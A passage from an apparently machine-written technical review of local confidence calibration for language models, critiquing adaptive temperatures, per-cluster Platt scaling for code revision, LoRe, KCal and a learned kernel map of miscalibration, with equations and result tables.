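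They tested 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Ministral families. They sampled ten answers to each question and measured confidence in seven ways. The simplest measure, which Nakkiran and colleagues also used, is the share of answers in the largest group with the same meaning. The table gives Llama's Brier scores with this measure. In SQuAD, the prompt includes a passage that contains the answer, and the model was right about 95% of the time.

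| Benchmark | Better of two fixed temperatures (0.5 and 1) | One fitted temperature | Vector scaling | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.147 | 0.140 | 0.147 | 0.150 |
| Natural Questions | 0.240 | 0.200 | 0.242 | 0.235 |
| SQuAD | 0.051 | 0.067 | 0.056 | 0.058 |

On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the single temperature beat the adaptive head in 12 of 14 comparisons, with seven measures per dataset. On SQuAD, it lost all seven comparisons and was also worse than either fixed temperature. The adaptive method therefore has no general advantage over a single temperature that uses the same losses.

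Two differences limit how far this result applies to the original experiment. Lamb and colleagues fitted each correction on about 60,000 questions from the benchmark they tested it on, so they did not test transfer from general instructions. They also applied the temperature before sampling, which can change both the answers and the ranking of questions by confidence. The exact control, a single temperature fitted on the Alpaca instructions with the new loss and tested on MMLU, is still missing.

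Most tokens carry little meaning, and the two groups draw opposite conclusions from this. Xie and colleagues argue that these filler tokens dominate the fit of a single temperature, which leaves the important tokens overconfident. Lamb and colleagues argue that a head with millions of parameters overfits to the filler, which a single temperature cannot do. Their evidence is that the head often reached almost zero training loss but did worse on the test questions.

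That evidence is indirect, but it fits their explanation. Changing the temperature cannot move the correct token to the top, so wherever another token ranks higher, the correct one has a probability of at most one half and a cross-entropy of at least 0.69. The average cross-entropy can approach zero only if the model already ranked nearly all the correct tokens first. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence about the few tokens that determine whether an answer is right.

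### Other temperatures that depend on the input

A temperature can also be set for each task instead of each token. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) does this by adapting a method by Shen and colleagues in which a separate network infers the temperature from the model's internal features.

Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, corrected the confidence of only selected tokens from Whisper, a speech-recognition model that becomes overconfident when the recording is noisy. A classifier first flags tokens that are likely to be wrong despite a confidence of at least 0.7. A second network then chooses a temperature above 1 for each flagged token, so the correction can only lower confidence. Both networks use Whisper's probabilities, the predicted token and a summary of the sound.

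In heavy noise, this lowered ECE from 0.086 to 0.036, while choosing one temperature per noise level lowered it only to 0.082. Using one temperature per recording for the flagged tokens lowered it to 0.040, so most of the gain did not require a separate temperature for every token.

The loss again complicates the comparison, because Huo and colleagues trained their networks partly to minimise a smoothed version of ECE, weighted ten times as heavily as cross-entropy. The selective method also did little to separate correct tokens from wrong ones. At the threshold where the two kinds of error have equal rates, that rate was 28.8% for the raw scores, 27.8% for the selective method and 27.4% for one temperature per noise level.

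The correction was trained only on recordings with heavy noise, and it could also worsen calibration in other conditions. When speech and noise were about equally loud (a signal-to-noise ratio between −5 and 0 decibels), ECE doubled from 0.038 to 0.076. It rose from 0.036 to 0.046 in somewhat clearer recordings and fell slightly in the clearest.

Liu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding*, studied a related problem in which the correct probabilities are known. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and a large model checks them all at once, which speeds up generation. If the draft model's probabilities are $q$ and the large model's are $p$, the chance of accepting a token is

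$$\sum_v \min(p_v, q_v).$$

The draft models were usually underconfident, so a temperature below 1 brought them closer to the large model. The table shows the average number of tokens produced per check, estimated by replaying saved text. Small networks set the learned temperatures using the draft model's hidden state, and some versions also used an earlier hidden state from the large model. The last column uses the best temperature for each token, chosen using the large model's probabilities.

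| Large model and draft method | No correction | One temperature per task | Learned, per token | Best possible, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, EAGLE-3 | 3.07 | 3.51 | 3.52 | 4.06 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, DFlash | 3.63 | 4.08 | 4.11 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, DSpark | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.48 | 4.92 |

The best temperature varied from token to token, but the learned networks achieved at most 5% of the possible gain over one temperature per task. Noisy labels cannot explain this, because the large model's exact probabilities were available for training. The small networks may have lacked the information or capacity to predict where the draft and large models would differ. Choosing the ideal temperature for a token requires the large model's probabilities for that token, but the draft model is meant to reduce how often the large model has to run.

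## Code revision: one calibrator per cluster

The experiments so far differ in their models, confidence scores and local methods all at once, so it is hard to tell why a local correction helps in some cases and not others. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, applied one local method to three code-editing tasks with the same 14 models. Calibration improved slightly on two tasks and much more on the third. A mismatch between the third task's labelled examples and its test examples explains these results better than the researchers' view that its errors were more heterogeneous.

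### Three tasks and five scores

In every task, a model receives a piece of code and returns a revised version.

- **Bug fixing** has 777 test examples in JavaScript and TypeScript. Each comes with a rule that the code breaks, taken from a static-analysis tool, which checks code without running it.
- **Vulnerability fixing** has 1,041 test examples of the same form, all of them security flaws.
- **Code review** has 900 test examples in nine programming languages, each with a human reviewer's comment to act on. The paper calls this set CR-Trans, because Gemini 2.5 Pro transformed the code and reworded the comments to make memorised answers less useful.

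The models are open instruction-tuned ones from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

Each task has two measures of correctness. Exact match requires the model's version to be identical to the developer's revision, ignoring whitespace. Edit progress only requires it to be closer to that revision than the original code was. If the original code was 20 edits away, a version that is 15 away counts as correct. Exact matches were rare in vulnerability fixing (at most 12%), so the researchers used edit progress and "checks passed" for that task. A version passes the checks if the tool's alarm disappears and no new one appears.

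Two of the five confidence scores, the average and the geometric mean of the token probabilities, cover the whole revision. Both tend to be close to 1 because most tokens in a revision have a probability near 1. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.30, the average is 0.98. The minimum token probability, a third score, is 0.30, which matters because a single wrong token can break a fix. The other two scores average over a small set of uncertain tokens, and one of them favours tokens that later tokens attend to strongly. Minimum token probability did best overall, so the results below use it unless otherwise noted.

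### Fitting a curve in each cluster

Local Platt scaling replaces the single Platt curve with several:

1. Convert each labelled example, including the model's revision, into an embedding with a separate model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Compress the embedding to 20 numbers with UMAP, which tries to keep similar examples close together, and append the raw confidence.
2. Group the examples with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clusters, decides how many there are and leaves isolated examples as outliers.
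3. In each cluster, fit a separate Platt curve, using the raw confidence itself instead of its logit.
4. For a new revision, find its nearest neighbour among the labelled examples and use that neighbour's cluster. If the new revision counts as an outlier, use either the global curve or the raw confidence.

Like the kd-tree cells of Manggala and colleagues, these clusters are formed without regard to whether the answers were correct, so the model's errors may not differ from one cluster to another.

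There were 1,917 labelled examples for bug fixing, 1,615 for vulnerability fixing and 1,917 for code review. The most common numbers of clusters were seven, four and five, so clusters averaged at most 274, 404 and 383 labels. Outliers lower these averages by an unknown amount. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, found that a Platt curve could need more than 64 labels to help, so a typical cluster probably had enough.

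The local method has more settings than the global one. Lin and colleagues tried five minimum cluster sizes from 50 to 150, six density thresholds and the two ways of handling outliers, and reported the best of the 60 combinations. They appear to have chosen that combination on the test examples, since they later asked how many test examples are needed to find it. Global Platt scaling involved no such search, so small differences in favour of the local method deserve some suspicion.

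### Results on each task

The table averages the published figures over the models. Bin coverage is the number of confidence bins, out of ten, that contain at least one answer. The last column shows the Brier score from giving every answer the model's overall test accuracy, $p$, as its confidence. That score is $p(1-p)$.

| Task and measure | ECE, global → local | Brier, global → local | Bin coverage, global → local | Brier, constant confidence |
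|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, exact match | 0.052 → 0.034 | 0.166 → 0.161 | 7.6 → 7.6 | 0.207 |
| Bug fixing, edit progress | 0.059 → 0.039 | 0.206 → 0.204 | 7.4 → 7.9 | 0.240 |
| Vulnerabilities, edit progress | 0.034 → 0.030 | 0.163 → 0.163 | 4.7 → 4.9 | 0.179 |
| Vulnerabilities, checks passed | 0.044 → 0.033 | 0.228 → 0.222 | 3.0 → 4.3 | 0.230 |
| Code review, exact match | 0.154 → 0.115 | 0.195 → 0.193 | 5.4 → 7.8 | 0.220 |
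| Code review, edit progress | 0.185 → 0.104 | 0.230 → 0.211 | 5.7 → 7.4 | 0.232 |

The row for checks passed leaves out two models for which the global curve put every answer in one bin.

ECE had little room to improve on bug fixing. With 777 answers spread over about eight bins, sampling noise alone would give even perfectly calibrated confidences an ECE of around 0.03.

Code review had the largest drops in ECE, but the Brier score fell substantially only for edit progress. For exact match, ECE fell by a quarter and coverage rose by more than two bins, while the Brier score hardly changed. For example, Llama-3.1-70B's ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.08, but its Brier score stayed at 0.22. The corrected confidences were probably worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which cancelled the benefit of better calibration. Higher coverage therefore doesn't show that the confidences became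 more informative.

### The finer score against the clusters

Spiess and colleagues had found that global Platt scaling of whole-sequence scores did not help with program repair. The fitted curve was often almost flat, so every answer received about the same confidence. Lin and colleagues had the same problem, and changing the score did more to fix it than clustering did. The next table gives average Brier scores for the models whose whole-sequence scores still covered at least two bins.

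| Task and measure | Models | Geometric mean, global | Minimum token, global | Minimum token, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, exact match | 11 | 0.204 | 0.165 | 0.161 |
| Bug fixing, edit progress | 12 | 0.233 | 0.208 | 0.204 |
| Vulnerabilities, edit progress | 9 | 0.181 | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Vulnerabilities, checks passed | 5 | 0.240 | 0.234 | 0.230 |
| Code review, exact match | 8 | 0.269 | 0.206 | 0.203 |
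| Code review, edit progress | 12 | 0.262 | 0.226 | 0.208 |

For exact matches in bug fixing, the finer score lowered the Brier score by 0.038 and clustering lowered it by another 0.005. The finer score contributed more than clustering in every row, though only slightly more for checks passed.

On code review, however, some of minimum token probability's advantage comes from how the researchers fitted the curves. The whole-sequence scores ranked answers better on this task. Their rank correlation with exact match ranged from 0.32 to 0.49 across models, compared with 0.25 to 0.48 for minimum token probability. But the whole-sequence scores lie so close together that a curve rising from 30% at a score of 0.97 to 70% at 0.99 needs a slope of about 85, and the regression penalises large slopes. Spreading the scores out before fitting would have been a fairer test. On bug fixing, minimum token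 probability also ranked answers better, so its gain there is easier to believe.

### Was code review more heterogeneous?

Lin and colleagues inferred heterogeneity from the high ECE that global Platt scaling left on code review, then treated the larger gain from the local method as confirmation. They did not measure it directly, for example by comparing average residuals between clusters. After these results, they also mapped the embeddings for one model, CodeLlama-70B. The code-review examples are more varied on this map, and the test examples lie partly apart from the labelled ones. The map describes only the inputs, so it does not show how the residuals vary.

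High ECE after global recalibration also doesn't indicate grouping loss, because ECE does not measure it. It means that either the recalibration curve has the wrong shape or the labelled and test answers come from different distributions. The shape was probably not the problem, because histogram binning and isotonic regression can fit many more shapes and still left an ECE of 0.19 to 0.23 for the two models tested.

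The labelled and test answers differed a lot in accuracy. For CodeLlama-70B, the global curve for the geometric mean was nearly flat, so it assigned every answer a confidence close to the model's accuracy on the labelled reviews. Those confidences reached only about 0.24, but 52% of the test answers were exact matches. Subtracting the ECE of 0.31 from that accuracy gives an average confidence of about 0.21, which should be close to the accuracy on the labelled reviews. For edit progress, the same calculation gives 0.41, compared with a test accuracy of 0.72. On bug fixing, this model's ECE for exact match was only 0.03.

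The sources of the data make such a gap plausible. The test reviews come from *CodeReviewQA* (2025), a benchmark by the same group. Lin, Liu and colleagues checked candidates by hand and kept only 13%, discarding comments that were unclear, that the developer had ignored or that belonged to different code. The labelled reviews come from an older, automatically collected dataset, described in *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022). Gemini filtered these reviews, but in a check of 50 examples it judged only 88% correctly. If the recorded revision does not match what the reviewer asked for, even a good answer counts as wrong.

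Spiess and colleagues had already shown that a Platt curve can transfer badly from one task to another. When they fitted one on line completion and applied it to writing whole functions, average ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54.

The local method could reduce this error without finding any heterogeneity. In all but four of the code-review cases, the best setting left outliers with their raw confidence, so these answers avoided a global curve that set confidence too low. The comparison lacks a control that uses the raw minimum token probability for every answer, which would show how much of the gain came from correcting less.

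A single global temperature offers a partial check because it has no bias term, so it cannot lower all confidences to the accuracy of the labelled set as easily as Platt scaling can. For CodeLlama-70B on exact match, its ECE was 0.09 and its Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.10 and 0.22 for local Platt scaling. However, its confidences covered four bins, while those from local Platt scaling covered eight. Local Platt scaling had the better Brier score for CodeLlama-70B on edit progress, and for Qwen2.5-72B, the other model compared, on both measures.

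Labels from the test distribution would probably have helped more than clusters. Subtracting the squared ECE from each model's Brier score, as in the estimate for adaptive temperatures, gives an upper bound on the Brier score that a perfect confidence-only correction would have reached on the test reviews. This bound averages 0.170 for exact match and 0.194 for edit progress, compared with scores of 0.193 and 0.211 for the local method. The local method would also improve with such labels, but Lin and colleagues needed 180 to 360 labelled reviews, or 20% to 40% of the test set, to find good settings for it, which is enough to refit a two-parameter global curve.

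### Cluster size and the quality of the raw score

Cluster size does not explain why code review gained more. Its clusters had about as many labels as those for vulnerability fixing, where the gains were small. The quality of the raw score also does not explain why code review gained more than bug fixing. The rank correlation between minimum token probability and exact match was 0.26 to 0.45 on bug fixing, almost the same as on code review.

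The raw score was weakest for checks passed, with correlations from 0.00 to 0.18. A global curve did little better there than a constant confidence. Clustering lowered the Brier score by about 0.007. Because ECE was already low, the clusters probably separated some answers that the score could not. Some security rules may be easier to satisfy than others. The lower Brier score is better evidence of a real gain from local calibration than the large drop in ECE on code review, but the gain is small enough that the search over settings could have produced part of it.

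*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that, for code, confidence estimates from a single pass through the model correlate only weakly with correctness. Features of the problem might therefore add useful information, and *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges, 2025) uses complexity, code length and programming language for this purpose. Grouping by language would also allow a direct test of heterogeneity on code review, by comparing the average residuals of the nine languages at equal confidence, using labels from the same source as the test reviews.

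A region can also be a single user. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* compared confidence with whether developers accepted a suggestion, using more than 24 million interactions in code editors. A general Platt curve did not consistently make confidence more useful, but one fitted to a single user could help when there was enough data from that user.

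## Learning a map of over- and underconfidence from hidden states

The code-revision experiments clustered similar inputs, but a model can be overconfident on one input and underconfident on a similar one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore train a small network to place inputs with errors in the same direction close together. The average residual around a point then estimates the miscalibration field there. Earlier methods also averaged errors over similar inputs, but they did not train a network to determine which inputs count as similar.

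### LoRe and fixed features

Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, describe each input by a fixed list of features and give nearby inputs more weight. The weight comes from a kernel, a function that falls from 1 towards 0 as two inputs get further apart:

$$k_\gamma(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_1}{d\,\gamma}\right).$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of $d$ features, the double bars add up the absolute differences between two lists, and the bandwidth $\gamma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. The local calibration error at $x$ is the size of the weighted average residual among labelled examples in the same confidence bin $B(x)$:

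$$\text{LCE}_\gamma(x) = \left| \frac{\sum_{i \in B(x)} k_\gamma(x, x_i)\,(f_i - y_i)}{\sum_{i \in B(x)} k_\gamma(x, x_i)} \right|.$$

Their correction method, LoRe (local recalibration), replaces the confidence at $x$ with the model's weighted accuracy on those examples. With a very large bandwidth, all the weights are equal and LoRe becomes histogram binning. With a very small bandwidth, every confidence becomes 1 or 0, depending on whether the model got the nearest labelled example right.

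For photographs, the method took features from Inception-v3, a different network from the classifier under test, and compressed them to between 2 and 50 numbers. In the best-calibrated confidence bin of an ImageNet classifier, average confidence and accuracy differed by 0.006, but the average local error was 0.041. Luo and colleagues conclude that the overconfident and underconfident photographs formed separate clusters. But some of the gap between 0.006 and 0.041 would appear without any clusters, because the absolute value of a noisy average is usually above zero even when the true error is zero.

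Their main result is that LoRe reduced miscalibration within groups even though it was not given the groups. They used four tasks, such as predicting whether a neighbourhood's crime rate was above the median, and grouped the test cases by attributes such as race or hair type. They measured the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence bin of any group. On average, LoRe reduced this gap by 50% compared with the raw scores and by 24% compared with the next best confidence-only method. In the crime task, the gap was 0.588 for the raw scores, 0.515 for histogram binning and 0.351 for LoRe. Fitting a separate temperature to each racial group gave 0.423, so LoRe did better without group information. With only 500 labelled neighbourhoods, the smaller groups probably had too few labels to fit their temperatures well.

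The Brier score improved much less. On ImageNet, it was 40.58 for LoRe and 40.59 for isotonic regression, in the paper's units. In the two tasks that used photographs of faces, the better version of LoRe beat the best confidence-only method by 0.008 and 0.014. These small gains are consistent with the larger improvement on the other measure, because errors in small groups barely affect the Brier score.

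LoRe depends heavily on its features. Two photographs may have similar features because both show dogs on grass, even if the classifier is overconfident on one and underconfident on the other. In *Taking a Step Back with KCal*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2022) trained a small network to reshape a classifier's hidden features, then estimated the probability of each class from nearby labelled examples. KCal discards the classifier's original probabilities. The image method of Barbera and colleagues also learns new features, but it uses kernel averages only during training, so it does not have to search for each new image's neighbours.

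Kobalczyk and van der Schaar keep the original confidence and learn where it is wrong. They did not test their method against LoRe or KCal.

### Averaging the residuals

The method represents each question by the language model's final-layer hidden state at the last token of the prompt. A network with two hidden layers of 512 units converts this state into 128 numbers, scaled so that the resulting vector has length 1. Write $\phi(x)$ for that vector. The weight between two inputs is

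$$K_\sigma(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is again a bandwidth. The estimate of the miscalibration field is the weighted average of the residuals $r_i = y_i - f_i$ of labelled examples:

$$\hat\delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i K_\sigma(x, x_i)\, r_i}{\sum_i K_\sigma(x, x_i)}.$$

Suppose a new question has three labelled neighbours with weights 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. The model was wrong on the first at confidence 0.8, right on the second at 0.8 and wrong on the third at 0.7, so the residuals are −0.8, +0.2 and −0.7. The estimate is

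$$\frac{1.0(-0.8) + 0.8(0.2) + 0.2(-0.7)}{1.0 + 0.8 + 0.2} = \frac{-0.78}{2.0} = -0.39,$$

which suggests that confidence is 0.39 too high around this question. Three neighbours are far too few, though. If the model had been right on the first one, its residual would have been +0.2 and the estimate would have been +0.11. In practice, the method averages over as many as 20,000 examples drawn at random from the training data, most of which have very little weight for any given question.

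### Training the network to avoid cancellation

If a neighbourhood mixes overconfident and underconfident inputs, their residuals cancel and the estimate is close to zero. The training objective therefore rewards estimates that are far from zero in either direction:

$$\hat J(\phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat\delta(x_i)^2.$$

In the earlier example with history and arithmetic questions, all answered at confidence 0.7, the field is +0.2 on history and −0.2 on arithmetic. If every neighbourhood contains equal numbers of both, the estimates and the objective are both close to zero. If the network separates the two topics, the objective rises to about 0.04.

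That is also the amount by which a perfect local correction would lower the Brier score in this example, and the match is no coincidence. Let $m$ be the true average residual among inputs with the same $\phi(x)$. The raw Brier score is $\mathbb{E}[R^2]$, and adding $m$ to each confidence changes it to

$$\mathbb{E}[(R - m)^2] = \mathbb{E}[R^2] - \mathbb{E}[m^2].$$

The objective estimates $\mathbb{E}[m^2]$, so the network looks for the arrangement of inputs that would improve the Brier score the most.

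However, the objective also rewards the network for finding errors that a confidence-only method could correct. LoRe avoids this by comparing only examples in the same confidence bin, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use no bins. In the earlier example with four equally large groups, the field was −0.15 for history and −0.25 for arithmetic at confidence 0.9, and +0.05 and −0.05 at confidence 0.6. Separating the two confidence levels gives average residuals of −0.2 and 0, and an objective of 0.02. Separating the two topics gives −0.05 and −0.15, and an objective of only 0.0125. A network that could make only one split would therefore separate the confidence levels. The network could also do this with a real language model, because the model computes its answer probabilities from the same hidden state that the network receives. Even when the map varies widely, isotonic regression may therefore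 have been able to correct nearly all the errors it shows.

### The penalty on small neighbourhoods

The network can also inflate the objective by moving every training example away from all the others. Each example is then its own only neighbour, so $\hat\delta(x_i)$ equals $r_i$ and the objective equals the raw Brier score. For the history and arithmetic questions, this would give 0.21, more than five times the 0.04 for the correct arrangement, although the network would have learned only which training answers were right.

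To prevent this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add up the weights around each example to get its neighbourhood mass, $m_i = \sum_j K_\sigma(x_i, x_j)$, and penalise masses below 20. The network minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\delta(x_i)^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\ 20 - m_i)^2.$$

An isolated example has a mass of 1, since its weight with itself is 1, so its penalty is $19^2\lambda = 361\lambda$. The penalty is 0.036 with $\lambda = 0.0001$, too little to cancel the benefit of isolation in the example, and 0.361 with $\lambda = 0.001$, more than enough to cancel it. This agrees with the synthetic tests, in which small bandwidths gave unstable results for $\lambda$ at or below 0.0001 and good results for $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.01.

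During training, the method computes weights only within batches of 1,024 examples. No weight exceeds 1, so reaching the target mass of 20 requires at least 20 examples, or about 2% of the batch. A smaller region can reach the target only by including inputs from outside it, which blurs the region. The finished map draws on 20,000 examples, which gives the same neighbourhood a mass of around 390 and makes its estimates much less noisy than those in training.

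Even with a mass of 20, the network can overfit. If a model is perfectly calibrated and right 70% of the time, the average of 20 equally weighted residuals has a variance of $0.21/20 \approx 0.01$. The objective counts this noise as a real pattern, and the network can make the apparent pattern stronger by grouping answers that were wrong by chance. KCal guards against this by predicting each training example's label from a separate set of background examples and, for new inputs, averaging over labelled data that was not used to learn the features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use the training residuals both to arrange the inputs and to compute the averages. Their test results are still fair because neither step uses the test labels, but computing the averages from a separate set of examples would probably make the estimates more reliable.

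### Choosing the settings

The training loss is not suitable for choosing the bandwidth $\sigma$ and the penalty strength $\lambda$, because its values are not comparable across different settings of either one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead choose the settings for which $f(x) + \hat\delta(x)$ has the lowest Brier score on a validation set. They use the same score to choose which training checkpoint to keep.

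This works without knowing the true field because the expected Brier score of the corrected confidences is the map's mean squared error, $\mathbb{E}[(\delta - \hat\delta)^2]$, plus an irreducible loss that is the same for every setting. The setting with the lowest score therefore gives the map closest to the true field, apart from noise in the validation set.

### From the map to a new confidence

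The sum $f(x) + \hat\delta(x)$ can fall below 0 or rise above 1 when the estimate is wrong. To keep the final confidence in range, the method uses the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from zero:

$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) - f(x)\tanh\big(\alpha|\hat\delta(x)|\big) & \text{if } \hat\delta(x) < 0,\\[4pt] f(x) + (1 - f(x))\tanh\big(\alpha|\hat\delta(x)|\big) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

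The tanh therefore sets the fraction of the distance to 0 or 1 that the confidence moves. $\alpha$ is a single number for all inputs, chosen on the validation set. If $\alpha = 1$, the confidence is 0.8 and the estimate is −0.39, as above, then $\tanh(0.39)$ is 0.37 and the new confidence is $0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.37 \approx 0.50$. Adding the estimate directly would give 0.41.

A single $\alpha$ cannot suit both overconfident and underconfident answers unless their confidence is near 0.5. A confidence of 0.8 can fall by 0.8 but rise by only 0.2, so an estimated error of the same size produces a downward correction four times as large as the upward one. The table shows what happens to two answers at 0.8, one with an error of −0.1 and the other +0.1, when the map estimates both errors correctly.

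| $\alpha$ | New confidence (correct value 0.70) | New confidence (correct value 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 1.3 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 3.0 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The first answer needs an $\alpha$ near 1.3 and the second needs one near 5.5. If the two kinds of answer are equally common, the best single $\alpha$ is about 1.5, which achieves 74% of the possible improvement in the Brier score. Adding the estimate to the confidence and clipping the result to between 0 and 1 would correct both answers exactly. The tanh map may still be useful when the estimates are noisy, because a small $\alpha$ shrinks every correction, but multiplying the estimates by a constant before adding them would do the same without treating the two directions differently.

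### What the variance bound proves

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove that the noise in an estimate shrinks as the neighbourhood mass grows. For a fixed arrangement of the inputs,

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat\delta(x)\big) \le \frac{C}{m(x)}, \qquad m(x) = \sum_i K_\sigma(x, x_i),$$

and $C$ is ¼ for the kernel they use. The proof is short. The estimate is an average with weights $w_i = K_\sigma(x, x_i)/m(x)$, and each residual has a variance of at most ¼, as any outcome that is 0 or 1 does. The variance of the estimate is therefore at most $\tfrac14\sum_i w_i^2$. Since no kernel value exceeds 1, squaring the values cannot increase them, and $\sum_i w_i^2$ is at most $1/m(x)$.

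The standard deviation is therefore at most 0.11 when the mass is 20, and at most 0.025 when the mass is 390. In the example with three neighbours, the mass was 2, so the bound is 0.35, almost as large as the estimate itself.

An estimate can have low variance and still be wrong. If every neighbourhood contains equal numbers of history and arithmetic questions, the estimate converges to zero as labels accumulate, even though the true field is +0.2 or −0.2. Barbera and colleagues' bound includes a term for this kind of bias, but the variance bound does not.

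The proof also assumes that the arrangement does not depend on the residuals, but the method learns the arrangement from them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say that the bound is "not a recovery guarantee for the learned geometry" and that the conditions for recovery are still an open problem.

For fixed features, a stronger theorem by Luo and colleagues guarantees that the estimated local error is within $\varepsilon$ of its expected value at all inputs simultaneously, if the number of labels is at least of order $d/(a^4\varepsilon^2)$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The quantity $a$ is a lower bound on the average kernel weight around any input, with examples in other confidence bins counted as zero. Halving $a$ multiplies the required number of labels by 16. But even this theorem concerns the average error over a neighbourhood, which may differ from the error at its centre.

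### Synthetic tests

Nobody knows the true miscalibration field of a language model, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar first tested the method on artificial data with a field they chose. Each dataset had 10,000 points in a plane, with 8,000 for training and 1,000 each for validation and testing. They scored each map by the correlation between its estimates and the true field at the test points.

In the first dataset, the points formed three clusters, with confidence too low in one, correct in another and too high in the third. At confidence 0.5, for example, the true chances of a correct answer were 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27. The reliability diagram for all the points looked close to perfect because the errors cancelled out. The method received no cluster labels, but its map had a correlation of 0.95 with the true field.

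Correlation measures how closely the map's values rise and fall with the correct ones, regardless of scale. If every value in the map were double the correct one, the correlation would still be 1, but adding the map to the confidences would replace each error with an equally large one in the opposite direction. The researchers say the map accurately recovers both sign and magnitude, which a correlation alone cannot show.

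The second set of tests used fields that vary smoothly. The true logit differed from the model's logit by

$$\Delta(x) = A \sin(2\pi k\, u^\top x),$$

a wave that runs across the plane in a fixed direction $u$. The amplitude $A$ ranged from 0.2 to 1.0, and the frequency $k$, the number of waves per unit of distance, ranged from 1 to 5. At confidence 0.5, an amplitude of 1.0 makes the confidence wrong by up to 0.23, and an amplitude of 0.2 by up to 0.05. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report high correlations for most combinations, with the weakest results when the amplitude was low and the frequency high.

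They also checked how well the corrected Brier score works for choosing the bandwidth and penalty strength. For each field, they tried a grid of combinations and compared the one chosen using the Brier score with the one that had the highest correlation. The table shows how much correlation was lost by using the Brier score.

| Frequency $k$ | $A=0.2$ | $A=0.4$ | $A=0.6$ | $A=0.8$ | $A=1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
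| 1 | 0.088 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.412 | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.562 | 0.017 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The median loss was 0.008, and no loss exceeded 0.044 at amplitudes of 0.4 and above. At an amplitude of 0.2, the choice could fail badly. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the chosen map's correlation was at most 0.44 at $k=4$ and 0.59 at $k=2$. The zero losses at $k=5$ mean only that no other combination in the grid did better, and all of them may have done poorly.

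The researchers attribute the failures partly to cases in which all the settings performed about equally well, so their ranking was mostly noise. That cannot explain the two largest losses, because a loss of 0.562 requires the best and worst settings to differ by at least 0.562.

A likelier explanation is that the validation set was too small. With an amplitude of 0.2 and confidences near 0.5, even a perfect map would lower the Brier score by only about 0.00125. With 1,000 validation points, the standard error of that improvement is about 0.0011, so a perfect map could easily appear no better than an empty one. At an amplitude of 1.0, the improvement is about five times its standard error. The method can therefore fail on weak fields even when one of its maps is good, because the validation score is too noisy to distinguish that map from the others.

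### Predicting the residual directly

A simpler approach is to train an ordinary network $g$ to predict the residual from the input by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_i - g(x_i)\big)^2.$$

Residual regression trains a network to predict the residual at each input. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best prediction is the average residual at that input, which is the miscalibration field's value there. The method needs no kernel, bandwidth or stored examples.

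Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared residual regression with the kernel method on the sine fields. At an amplitude of 1.0, residual regression worked well for frequencies of 1 and 2 but deteriorated at 3. At 4 and 5, its correlation with the true field was close to zero for every network size they tried, up to three layers of 1,024 units trained for 300 passes through the data. The kernel method still worked at frequencies of 4 and 5, using two layers of 256 units and about 100 passes.

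The researchers think the results differ because residual regression has to learn from individual residuals, which are very noisy, while the kernel method averages them first. But noise alone cannot explain the difference, because residual regression succeeded at a frequency of 1 and failed at 4, with the same amplitude and nearly the same noise in each residual. A regression network also pools labels, since a smooth function cannot follow every residual separately. The two methods also have almost the same goal, because lowering the squared error of the predicted residuals is equivalent to improving the Brier score of the corrected confidences.

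The results suggest instead that the regression networks had trouble fitting a function that changes sign many times over a short distance. The kernel method's network has an easier task because it only has to bring points with similar errors together, and the stored residuals then supply the values. The researchers compared the kernel method with residual regression only on the sine fields, so this advantage may not carry over to language models. It may be smaller if their miscalibration changes sign less rapidly across hidden states than the sine fields do across the plane.

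## Twelve language models: where the learned map helped

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar had no true field to compare their maps with on real language models. Instead, they checked whether the regions a map picked out were badly calibrated on new examples, and whether the map corrected those regions better than a confidence-only method did. The maps found such regions for some models and datasets but not for most. It is harder to establish how much of the error in those regions a confidence-only method could have fixed.

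### Models, datasets and regions

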